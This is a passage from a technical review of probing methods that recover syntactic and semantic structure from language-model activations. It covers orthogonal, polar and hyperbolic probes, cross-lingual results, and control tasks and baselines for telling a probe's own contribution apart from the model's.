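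| Task | Standard probe | Orthogonal, trained alone | Orthogonal, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Dependency depth | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| WordNet distance | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.792 |
| WordNet depth | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Position distance | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Position depth | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Random-tree distance | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
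| Random-tree depth | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| **Selectivity** | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.726 |

For dependency distance, the standard probe and an orthogonal probe trained only on this task show no statistically significant difference, and their UUAS is nearly the same, at 82.29% and 82.47%. Training on distance and depth together lowers UUAS to 80.86% but gives directed trees in a single run, with the correct head for 77.51% of words. Training on all eight tasks lowers UUAS to 79.03%.

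The rotation is essential. With a scaling vector alone, applied to BERT's original coordinates, the correlation for dependency distance is only 0.513.

Selectivity here is the average of the six linguistic and positional scores minus the average of the two random-tree scores. It rises from 0.673 to 0.726 because the random-tree average falls from 0.224 to 0.158, while the other average falls only from 0.896 to 0.883. Most of the improvement comes from depth. The gap between real and random trees grows from 0.650 to 0.745 for depth, but only from 0.601 to 0.624 for distance. The probe achieves nearly all of the distance gain even when it learns distance alone.

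On a single task, the orthogonal probe can make the same predictions as the standard probe, so training must explain why it memorises less. One possible cause is that the shrinking weights lower the rank. On all eight tasks together, the orthogonal probe is more restricted. Its one rotation and eight scaling vectors have about 532,000 degrees of freedom, compared with about 4.2 million for eight separate standard probes.

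### How many dimensions does each structure need?

To count the dimensions a probe uses, Limisiewicz and Mareček set every weight below $10^{-4}$ to zero, which left the scores practically unchanged. They also tested how much the remaining dimensions mattered by dropping half of them at random or training with a strong sparsity penalty ($\lambda_S=0.1$). These tests used a separate probe for each task.

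| Task | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation with half dropped | Dimensions with strong penalty | Correlation with strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | 189 | 0.842 | 0.741 | 14 | 0.746 |
| Dependency depth | 137 | 0.858 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.822 |
| WordNet distance | 263 | 0.805 | 0.722 | 52 | 0.737 |
| WordNet depth | 19 | 0.884 | 0.784 | 10 | 0.836 |
| Position distance | 98 | 0.979 | 0.627 | 11 | 0.970 |
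| Position depth | 20 | 0.983 | 0.526 | 3 | 0.981 |

A single direction in BERT's 1,024-dimensional space is enough to predict dependency depth with a correlation of 0.822. The prediction is the square of the word's coordinate along that direction. In principle, one dimension can be enough for any depth task, because depth is a single number per word. Tree distances need more dimensions to keep the tree's edges perpendicular, and even with 14 dimensions the correlation is only 0.746. Position distances need fewer dimensions than tree distances because the words form a chain, and placing them along a straight line puts all the distances between them in the correct order.

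The number of dimensions a probe uses depends on how it is trained as well as on the model. A mild sparsity penalty reduces the dimensions for dependency distance from 189 to 76 and lowers the correlation by only 0.007, so the first figure doesn't show that BERT stores syntax in 189 dimensions. For WordNet, depth took 19 dimensions and distance took 263, or 92 with the mild penalty, although *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as roughly twenty dimensions for both.

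Limisiewicz and Mareček interpret the size of a weight as the relevance of its dimension, since the rotation doesn't change distances. But a dimension's contribution to a distance also depends on how much the activations vary along it, so a small weight on a dimension with large variation can contribute more than a large weight on one that hardly varies.

### Are syntax and word meaning perpendicular?

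The table shows how many dimensions each pair of distance tasks shares when all eight tasks are trained together on layer 16, where the probe recovers dependency trees best. If two tasks used random sets of 126 and 131 of the 1,024 dimensions, they would share 126 × 131 / 1,024 ≈ 16 on average.

| Pair of structures | Dimensions used by each | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and WordNet | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
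| Syntax and position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Syntax and random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |
| WordNet and position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| WordNet and random trees | 131 and 262 | 19 | 34 |
| Position and random trees | 70 and 262 | 50 | 18 |

The distance tasks for syntax and WordNet share no dimensions, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million times. The depth tasks also share none with each other or with the other structure's distance task. But within syntax, 48 of the 62 dimensions used for depth are also used for distance.

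Syntax and position share more than twice as many dimensions as expected by chance. Limisiewicz and Mareček's explanation is that one can often infer dependency edges from the words' relative positions. The overlap also fits the bias towards nearby words that Diego-Simón and colleagues found, so a syntax probe may rely partly on word order.

The overlap between position and random trees is harder to explain, because a random tree should have nothing to do with word order. Perhaps the method that generated the trees tied a word's place in the tree to its place in the sentence. A probe could then predict random trees slightly better than chance without memorising them, so its scores on those trees would overstate how much it had memorised.

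The complete separation of syntax and WordNet is partly built into the probe's design, which allows two dimensions only to be identical or perpendicular. The real evidence is that joint training lowers the correlation by only about 0.01 for both dependency distance and WordNet distance, so perpendicular subspaces can represent both structures almost as well as unrestricted ones.

This doesn't show that the WordNet dimensions contain no syntax. The probe needs only one set of dimensions that works, and BERT may hold the same information in several places. Limisiewicz and Mareček claim that BERT encodes the shapes of the two hierarchies separately, not that its syntactic and lexical information are unrelated, and they expect that other annotations could produce an overlap.

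#### The separation depends on the layer

| Layer | Syntax dimensions | WordNet dimensions | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 551 | 43 | 59 |
| 6 | 81 | 346 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 | 126 | 131 | 0 | 16 |
| 24 | 463 | 173 | 82 | 78 |

The overlap is a little below chance in the first layer, almost zero in the middle layers, and about at chance in the top layer. The separation is therefore specific to BERT's middle layers.

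The same training procedure leaves 82 shared dimensions in the top layer, and 23 between syntax and position in layer 16, so whether it separates tasks depends partly on what is in the activations. Training could still turn a partial separation into a complete one, because once the WordNet weight of a dimension is close to zero, the WordNet task hardly affects the direction of that axis and syntax can adjust it freely.

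#### Would another training run find the same dimensions?

Limisiewicz and Mareček acknowledge that their loss is not convex, so training can end in different solutions depending on where it starts. The standard probe's loss, which they contrast with theirs, is convex only as a function of $A=B^\top B$, whereas training adjusts $B$. In one dimension with a target distance of 1, for example, the loss $|1-b^2|$ has two minima, at 1 and −1, with a peak between them. Local minima are therefore a possible problem for both probes, but the orthogonal probe's weights can also get stuck at zero.

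The scores hardly vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for dependency distance in joint training, but the overlap counts are reported without any measure of spread. Two runs with equal scores could select different dimensions, so repeating the count with several random starts would be a useful check.

Some of the axes are also arbitrary. If two dimensions have equal weights in every scaling vector, we can rotate them into each other without changing any prediction, so it makes little sense to look for the meaning of a single dimension. The rotation doesn't change the overlap counts either, because both dimensions are used for the same tasks before and after it. But when the weights are only nearly equal, the data determine the axes weakly, and small changes in training could rotate them.

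In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of stability check on probes for a different task, in which language models find paths through small binary trees. They trained the probes on five separate parts of the data and found very similar subspaces each time. Their test was easier to pass, though, because the subspaces had five dimensions within a space of only ten, where two random subspaces of that size already overlap by half, measured by the average squared cosine of the angles between them.

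#### Does the WordNet probe find a hierarchy?

Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each noun or verb in WordNet by its dictionary form and part of speech. If every occurrence of "mouse" gets the same depth, a probe can succeed by recognising the word and memorising its depth. Random trees don't control for this, because knowing a word doesn't help predict its place in a random tree.

Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that shows how large this effect can be. A probe on BERT classified whether one word was a hypernym of another. Its accuracy was above 0.90 when the more specific word had appeared in its training data, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new. That was a different kind of probe, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But the dimensions that Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe selected for WordNet may largely encode which word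 is present rather than a hierarchy of meanings. The probe would then have separated syntax from word identity, which is less surprising.

Cao and colleagues also point out that the 2021 result covers only pairs of words within the same sentence, and that the paper doesn't make clear whether the words had one sense or several. For example, "mouse" has the same dictionary form whether it means the animal or the computer device, but the two senses have different places in WordNet.

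### Nine languages

The same factorisation can also compare languages. In *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) applied it to multilingual BERT in English, Spanish, French, Slovene, Finnish, Basque, Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese, with 4,000 sentences from each treebank. They probed for syntax and WordNet together and compared three arrangements. The languages had separate rotations and scaling vectors in the first, separate rotations but shared scaling vectors in the second, and a shared rotation and shared scaling vectors in the third.

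| Task | Correlation with separate probes | Change with shared scaling vectors | Change with everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | 0.828 | 0.000 | −0.015 |
| Dependency depth | 0.849 | −0.002 | −0.016 |
| WordNet distance | 0.735 | +0.004 | −0.030 |
| WordNet depth | 0.845 | +0.005 | −0.079 |

Sharing only the scaling vectors across languages barely lowers the probe's performance. Because a rotation can turn any subspace into any other of the same dimension, this sharing requires only that every language has the same weights for each task and the same overlaps between tasks. Two languages could meet this condition while placing corresponding words quite differently within those subspaces. The result therefore doesn't establish Limisiewicz and Mareček's interpretation that the representations of different languages have the same shape and differ only by a rotation.

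Sharing the whole probe across languages is a stricter test, because all languages must then use the same directions. For dependency distance, English and Finnish lose nothing, even though they are unrelated. Spanish and French lose less than 0.01, and Chinese loses the most, at 0.039. The average loss for WordNet depth is larger, mainly because Arabic loses 0.305. Languages with grammar closer to English tend to lose less, and this similarity matters more than the size of the language's Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data.

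The directions that languages share are useful for parsing a language without any annotated sentences. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained a fully shared probe on the other eight languages, it found the correct head for 58.8% of Basque words, compared with 50.3% for an earlier parser built on the same model. The version with a separate rotation for Basque reached only 39.1%, because it had no Basque trees to learn the rotation from. With 1,000 annotated Basque sentences, it reached 66.0% and the shared probe reached 63.5%. The earlier parser, whose training could also adjust the language model, reached 74.8% with the same number of sentences.

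The multilingual experiment also repeated the count of shared dimensions, using a separate rotation for each language and the same scaling vectors for all of them. At layer 7, dependency distance used 142 of the 768 dimensions and WordNet distance used 58. They shared none, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The two structures overlapped only in their depth tasks, which shared one dimension. This makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of one model or training run, but the WordNet probe may still rely on word identity, since the lexical task was the same.

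### Uses since 2025

Agarwal and colleagues trained an orthogonal probe on each of their 32 models, which have up to 8 billion parameters and include Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. For each model they used the layer where the standard probe had worked best. The two probes' scores were strongly correlated across models, as expected from two versions of the same distance. The orthogonal probe could use every dimension of the activations instead of only 256, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the extra dimensions were not critical.

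Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether models with higher probe scores are better at grammar, using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The orthogonal probe's scores did not significantly predict overall accuracy (p = 0.157). Among 13 areas of grammar, they predicted accuracy only on agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues caution against giving this result much weight, because a probe they had designed to ignore syntax predicted accuracy in one of the other areas.

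The study's orthogonal probe was trained only on dependency distance, so the results don't show whether syntax and word meaning are separate in newer models. No one appears to have published a probe trained jointly on several structures in these models.

In the closest recent comparison, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of five kinds of structure: variables in order of size, objects on a grid, people interacting, family trees and metro maps. They trained a separate probe for each kind, with no shared rotation. Each probe used distance to show whether two things were related and direction to show how. The subspaces were largely disjoint, except for a clear overlap between objects on a grid and variables in order of size, which both involve ordering things along an axis.

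In 2021, Limisiewicz and Mareček argued that one can't compare separately trained probes because each has its own rotation, so their dimensions don't correspond. This is true of individual dimensions, but one can measure the angles between whole subspaces without matching their axes. Separate training also has the advantage of letting subspaces meet at any angle. However, the five kinds of description also differ in vocabulary and in the prompts that introduce them, so some of the separation may come from the texts. Limisiewicz and Mareček avoided this problem by probing the same sentences for every structure.

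## Can the geometry also show the type and direction of each relation?

Distances between words can show that "cat" and "chased" are linked, but not which governs the other or whether "cat" is the subject or the object. The words' depths in the tree give the direction of the relation. To find its type, researchers look at which way the vector between the two words points. The polar probe combines distance with this angle, and in three language models it recovers 61 to 70% of edges with both the correct head and the correct label.

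### Direction from depth

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Artur Kulmizev and colleagues take the direction of each edge from Hewitt and Manning's depth probe. For each pair of words, they allow only an arrow from the shallower word to the deeper one. They score each arrow by the negative of the predicted distance, so close pairs score highest. They also add an artificial root with a single arrow to the shallowest word. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree of arrows with the highest total score.

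The algorithm can handle arrows that form loops, but none can form here because every arrow leads to a deeper word. The procedure therefore simply assigns each word the closest shallower word as its head.

The invented probe A wrongly linked "yesterday" to "mice" in "The cat chased mice yesterday". The error remains if the depth probe ranks "mice" as shallower than "yesterday", but if it ranks "yesterday" just above "mice", both words attach to "chased" and the whole tree is correct. The depth ranking can also break a correct edge. If the probe ranks "the" as shallower than "cat", "the" attaches to "chased" instead of "cat".

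On multilingual BERT, this method finds the correct head for 71% of words in Russian, 52% in Turkish and 51% in Chinese, using Universal Dependencies trees. The Russian treebank is by far the largest, but cutting all the treebanks to the size of the smallest made little difference overall. A parser that could also adjust BERT averaged 89.9% over the 13 languages that Kulmizev and colleagues studied.

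Depth still doesn't identify the type of relation. "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" have the same distances between words and the same depths, even though the subject and object are swapped.

### Difference vectors in multilingual BERT

Chi and colleagues looked at the vectors between linked words instead of their lengths. They trained a distance probe of rank 32 on trees from 11 languages, without showing it any relation labels. For each edge they then computed

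$$v=B(h_{\text{head}}-h_{\text{dependent}}).$$

They plotted 100,000 of these vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close. The vectors formed clusters that largely matched the Universal Dependencies labels, and edges of the same type from different languages fell into the same cluster.

Some clusters did not match the official labels. Adjectives before the noun clustered separately from adjectives after it, and determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. Indirect objects clustered with direct objects. A linguist might draw some of these divisions, while others seem to follow word order.

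The probe was trained without the relation labels, so it can't have memorised them. But the annotated trees supplied the linked pairs and the head of each pair, so the plots are evidence about the type of each relation but not its direction. Parts of speech may explain many of the clusters. An edge from a noun to an article will differ from an edge from a verb to a noun even if the model doesn't represent grammatical relations. Subjects and objects are a harder test, because both usually link a verb to a noun.

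The distance probe did seem to help here. When Chi and colleagues instead reduced the activations to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, the main clusters remained, but subjects and objects overlapped and adjectives after the noun split up by language. The probe apparently removed some information about the language and kept more of the syntax.

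The t-SNE plots don't show that each relation has one direction of its own, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods and a relation can form several tight clusters that point in different directions. When Chi and colleagues used PCA to plot the probe's vectors in two dimensions, they saw no significant trends. They describe their analysis of relation types as qualitative.

### The polar probe

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a probe to give each type of relation a single direction. The distance between two words shows whether they are linked, and the direction of the vector between them, like the angle in polar coordinates, shows the type of link and which word is the head.

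The probe is still one matrix $B$, but its training adds an angular loss. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the differences between head and dependent for two edges, which may come from different sentences. The angular loss is the average over pairs of edges of

$$\Big(\cos(Bs,Bs')-\mathbf 1[\text{same type}]\Big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\text{same type}]$ is 1 if the two edges have the same label and 0 otherwise. Edges of the same type should therefore be parallel, and edges of different types should be perpendicular. The full objective is

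$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{distance}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{angle}},\qquad \lambda=10,$$

where the distance loss is an L1 loss, as in the structural probe.

After training, summing the vectors of all edges of one type gives a prototype for that type. To parse a new sentence, the probe first builds a spanning tree from the predicted distances. It then compares each edge in the tree with every prototype and picks the type with the largest absolute cosine similarity. The sign of that similarity shows which word is the head, so no depth probe is needed. For example, if the vector "cat" minus "chased" has a similarity of −0.9 to the subject prototype and 0.1 to the object prototype, the probe labels the relation as subject and "chased" as the head.

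### How well it reads types and heads

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probe on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank and tested it on 1,869. They probed BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and the probe worked best at layer 16 in all three. The labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of edges with both the correct head and the correct label, reached 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-7B, LAS was about 90% higher than the structural probe's across layers, while UUAS was about the same for both probes. LAS was highest with 128 dimensions, so encoding relation types required few or no extra dimensions.

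The LAS comparison is uneven because the polar probe was trained on relation labels and the structural probe wasn't. It shows that a linear map can find consistent directions for relations, but not that the polar probe is better than other probes trained on labels. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that their probe matches a more complicated one by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, which was also trained on labels.

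They also measured how well angles separate the types. Their score, AUC, is the probability that two edges of the same type are more nearly parallel than two edges of different types, so guessing gives 50%.

| Vectors | AUC for relation type (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95 |
| Raw activations, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar probe on a model with random weights | 50 |

The structural probe separates relation types less well than the raw activations do. This seems to contradict the clearer clusters that Chi and colleagues saw, but the two results come from different measures, models and languages. AUC measures how well a single direction picks out each relation, while t-SNE can show clusters without such a direction.

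The score for the random model is suspiciously low. Even a network with random weights usually gives "the" a recognisable vector, and "the" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe should do somewhat better than chance. Perhaps the probe failed to train on the random model. If so, the control is weak evidence of how much the probe could learn by recognising words.

Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote 100 nested sentences, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", together with shorter versions. They projected the probe's word vectors to two dimensions with PCA. The words of the main clause, such as "book", "fascinates" and "teacher", stayed in nearly the same positions whether or not the sentence contained the nested clauses. This suggests that the same code applies at different levels of nesting, but the evidence is mainly visual, and the probe's predicted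 trees for these sentences contained some errors. In their later tests on controlled sentences, the polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe as linked words got further apart.

The scores support the claim that lengths and angles in some linear subspace conveniently describe the syntax. Zhou (2026), in the university lecture *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models*, distinguishes this from the stronger claim that language models use a polar coordinate system internally.

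### Parallel edges and exact distances conflict

The polar probe can't meet both parts of its objective exactly. Matching every tree distance requires all edges in a sentence to be perpendicular to each other, but the angular loss pushes edges of the same type to be parallel.

"The cat chased the mouse" has two determiner edges. Suppose that the subject, object and determiner relations have the perpendicular unit vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$:

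| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| chased | 0 |
| cat | $a$ |
| mouse | $b$ |
| the (cat) | $a+c$ |
| the (mouse) | $b+c$ |

The two articles differ by $a-b$, which has squared length 2, although they are four edges apart in the tree. The spanning tree is still correct, because linked words are at distance 1 and all other pairs are further apart.

The conflict is worse when one word has two dependents of the same type. In "big old house", both adjectives would land on the same point, so the spanning tree would link them to each other and lose one of the edges to "house". The tree can keep both edges only if the angle between the two edges is at least 60°, which limits their cosine similarity to 0.5, but the angular loss is lowest at 1.

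In practice the probe has to be a compromise. The polar probe matches the structural probe on UUAS, so the compromise lowers that score little. It may reduce distance correlation more, because that score would reflect errors like the one between the two articles, but Diego-Simón and colleagues did not report it for the polar probe.

### Angles and scaling vectors

The orthogonal probe separates whole structures by giving each its own scaling vector. One could try the same for relations, with a scaling vector that keeps only the subject direction. With the vectors above, the squared distance from "chased" would be 1 for "cat" and 0 for "mouse". But the formula squares each coordinate, so "chased" minus "cat" gives the same result as "cat" minus "chased". A scaling vector can therefore pick out a relation's type but not its direction, whereas an angle preserves the sign of the difference between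 the two words' vectors.

Each scaling vector defines its own set of distances between all the words, which suits two separate hierarchies, while the polar probe has only one set of distances and represents relations as directions within it. In both methods, part of the separation comes from the design. The polar probe's angular loss pushes different relations to be perpendicular, so perpendicular relations in the trained probe don't show that the language model itself separates them.

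Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest hyperbolic versions of the polar probe as future work, but angles are harder to use in hyperbolic space. In flat space, we can move a vector from one sentence to another and compare directions. When space is curved, the vector's final direction depends on the path it takes, so a hyperbolic polar probe would need a rule for choosing that path. It could instead compare vectors before mapping them into hyperbolic space, but then curvature would play no part in recognising relation types.

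### Extensions beyond syntax

Two studies from 2026 extend this work beyond syntax, and only one of them uses angles. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) returned to the plain distance probe and applied it to speech sounds, nouns in WordNet and dependency trees, using both text models and models trained on recorded speech. Their results are therefore relevant to what distances can show, but not to the type or direction of relations.

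For syntax, the distance correlation reached 0.82 on Llama-2-13B, 0.81 on Pythia-1.4B and 0.76 on Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model with 94 million parameters. Speech models trained on French, music or environmental sounds also scored fairly high on English sentences. Orhan and colleagues found that these models' distances matched a simple left-to-right chain about as well as they matched the real trees, so a high correlation alone does not show that a model encodes syntax. Only the models trained on English speech matched the trees better than the chain.

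In the WordNet study, the best correlation on nouns held out from training was 0.41, on Llama-2-13B, much weaker than the correlation of about 0.8 that the earlier orthogonal probe reached on BERT-large. The tasks differ, because Orhan and colleagues probed nouns from across the whole hierarchy rather than pairs within a sentence. But the gap fits the suspicion that the orthogonal probe relied partly on recognising words.

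Diego-Simón and colleagues extended the polar probe in their work on the meaning of short descriptions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for whether two things were related and 0.5 to 0.7 for how they were related. The score for relation type was also less robust, falling by more than half for metro maps and for people interacting when the descriptions included two more items.

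They acknowledge that a flat space can't represent some structures exactly with one direction per relation. For example, three sisters are all siblings of each other, and no single direction leads from each sister to both of the others. They therefore gave the sibling relation no direction. The two adjectives pose a similar problem, because there too one relation holds several times among the same few items.

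### Which relations does a distance probe recover?

A probe trained only on distances may still recover some relations much better than others. In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues measured this in five models for 42 Penn Treebank relations, scoring each relation by the share of its edges that appear in the recovered tree.

Objects did better than subjects. How often a relation occurs doesn't explain the differences. Passive auxiliaries did far better than adverbial clauses, although the development data contain similar numbers of each (286 and 293 edges).

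The distance between the words in the sentence explains more. Probes recover fixed expressions such as "as well as" accurately, and at least nine in ten edges in these expressions join neighbouring words, while about a tenth of adverbial-clause edges span 17 words or more. On average, accuracy falls steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. But it hardly changes with distance for clauses that serve as objects, as in "I think he needs cookies", even though they cover the widest range of distances.

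The variety of head words also matters. Vigneaux and colleagues measure it with a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often the word $x$ is the head in a given relation, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of the words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads give 1 bit of diversity if their similarity is 0, and 0.42 bits if it is 0.5.

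A regression on the average distance, the spread of distances and the diversity of heads explains 61 to 75% of the variation between relations, depending on the model. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the coefficients for the logarithm of distance, assuming the logarithm is natural.

| Model | Best UUAS (%) | Variation explained (%) | Effect of one more bit of head diversity | Effect of doubling all distances |
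|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 | 74 | −8.2 | −17.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 | 61 | −6.7 | −15.7 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 | 70 | −5.6 | −15.0 |
| GPT-2-base | 77.6 | 74 | −7.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 | 75 | −6.9 | −13.4 |

The effects are similar in all five models, even though GPT-J-6B is far larger than the others. The diversity of dependents has no comparable effect.

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on how abstractly language models represent syntax. A fully abstract subject relation would look the same whatever the verb. But the limit could also come from the probe, which uses one matrix for every head word. A model could treat all verbs alike in a way that a single linear map can't capture.

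When the same analysis was run on a model trained on shuffled sentences, the effect of distance disappeared and the effect of head diversity changed sign. The treebank and the scoring alone therefore probably don't explain the pattern. The probe could still be the cause, because it recovered almost no syntax from the model trained on shuffled sentences.

### What an average UUAS hides

UUAS is the average of the scores for each relation type, weighted by number of edges, so a few common relations dominate it. In the test data, six relations account for 57% of the 47,332 edges: prepositions, their objects, determiners, noun compounds, subjects and adjectives. Adverbial clauses account for 0.8%, so a new geometry that recovered an extra 50% of them would raise UUAS by only 0.4 points.

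Large differences can also cancel out. A 10-point gain on determiners would offset a 23-point loss on relative clauses, adverbial clauses, clausal subjects and objects, and parataxis (loosely joined clauses) together. Two geometries could therefore have equal UUAS even if one was much worse at linking clauses, where we would most expect a geometry suited to hierarchies to help.

On BERT-base, non-linear Euclidean probes matched the hyperbolic probe's overall gain in UUAS, but they may have improved on different relations. Comparing the probes' scores for each relation, at matching distances between words, would show whether hyperbolic distance helps recover any type of edge that the non-linear Euclidean probes miss.

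## How can a gain from the model be told from a gain from the probe?

A single score depends on both the model's activations and the probe, so it can't show which one produced a gain. Researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed and see which change raises the score. The published tests don't settle where the hyperbolic probe's gain comes from. But on multilingual BERT, changing only a probe's training target has raised UUAS by as much as hyperbolic distance did on BERT-base.

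### Two readings of the same gain

Chen and colleagues suggest that the hyperbolic probe may score better because it is more sensitive to syntax deep in the tree, or because BERT arranges syntax in a way that isn't Euclidean. Either explanation would mean that the Euclidean probe underestimates how much syntax BERT encodes. This is plausible, because BERT could encode depth in a word's position relative to the centre, which isn't reflected in Euclidean distance.

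The other possibility is that part of the tree comes from the distance formula. Suppose a probe has placed "chased" at the centre, with "mice" and "yesterday" each at distance 1 from it and 60° apart. In flat space the three words form an equilateral triangle, so "yesterday" is equally close to both possible heads. With curvature −1, the squared distance from "yesterday" to "mice" grows to 1.25, while that to "chased" stays at 1. The hyperbolic probe now picks the right head, but only because its formula gives larger distances between words that are away from the centre. If words with two plausible heads usually depend on the one nearer the root in the treebank, this effect raises the score even if nothing in BERT corresponds to it.

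### Control tasks and selectivity

Control tasks replace the correct answers with random ones that a probe can only memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. For dependency edges, they randomly picked one of three rules for each word: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

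These are the results on ELMo's first layer, in per cent. The network has one hidden layer. The simpler probe is linear for tags, and for heads it is bilinear, multiplying two words' vectors through a single matrix.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
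| Heads, network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tags, the network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but memorises far more, so its gain may come from memorisation. On syntactic heads, it is 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, but its selectivity is negative. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless think that the bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about trees. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a gain, but it does not show that the gain is spurious.

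Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. A control task may also fail to isolate the probe's own contribution. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on trained prompts reached 74.5% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the language model contributes nothing to a random task.

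A more basic obstacle for structural probes is that control tasks assign answers to single words, while a structural probe reconstructs a whole sentence, as White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*. A control task that attaches each word to itself, the first word or the last word rarely produces a tree, so the probe usually has no tree distances to learn. Limisiewicz and Mareček used random trees for their orthogonal probe, which avoids this problem. But random trees mainly test memorisation, so they do little to address the worry that hyperbolic distance favours plausible trees.

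A control can test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run leads to success. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where guessing gets 0.5.

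For syntax, the equivalent would be to give each sentence the tree of another sentence of the same length. A probe could then learn where edges usually fall but nothing about each sentence's own structure. If the hyperbolic probe beat the Euclidean one on such trees, it would be better at guessing typical trees.

### What baseline embeddings can rule out

Baseline embeddings test the opposite case, in which the task is real but the activations lack syntax. A high score on them shows that the probe is parsing by itself or relying on word order. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), a linear probe on Qwen3-32B predicts which of an AI agent's tool calls depend on each other. Its AUROC is 0.869, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But a probe given only five numbers about the calls' positions reaches 0.792, and one on a randomly initialised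 model reaches 0.755. The 0.869 is therefore much weaker evidence about the trained model than a comparison with guessing alone would suggest.

Position matters for syntax probes too. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which dependencies a polar probe would detect. The best predictors were the distance between the words in the sentence and their depth in the tree. How surprising the words were was less predictive.

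A low score on a baseline shows only that the probe can't build trees from almost nothing. The probe may still add something when the activations contain part of a tree. A preference for plausible trees can settle a choice between two candidate heads, as in the example of "yesterday", but it helps much less when the activations leave twenty candidates open. Chen and colleagues' Euclidean probe recovers about 27% of edges from ELMo's context-free vectors and about 80% from BERT-base, so the lack of a gain on the ELMo vectors is weak evidence that there is none on BERT-base.

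A baseline with partial information would be a better test. Hewitt and Manning's untrained layer is a candidate, but Chen and colleagues report no hyperbolic score for it. An untrained layer has learned no syntax, but it mixes information from neighbouring words, which the probe can use. Hewitt and Liang found that a bilinear probe identified 79.9% of heads on a similar untrained network, compared with 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. The control task complements this comparison. Selectivity was −4.3 on the untrained network and 6.7 on ELMo's first layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising words in the untrained network.

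### A recurrent layer and joint training

Chen and colleagues' main defence is that their probe gains on BERT but not on baselines, so it can't simply be a better parser. Two experiments in their appendix weaken this defence. In the first, each probe learned distances and depths together. In the second, they also added a recurrent layer, which reads the whole sentence before the probe measures any distances, to show how a probe turns into a parser. These are the UUAS scores in per cent:

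| Activations | Euclidean | Hyperbolic | Euclidean, recurrent | Hyperbolic, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, context-free word vectors | 20.1 | 19.3 | 68.4 | 74.1 |
| Word positions only | 43.4 | 45.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
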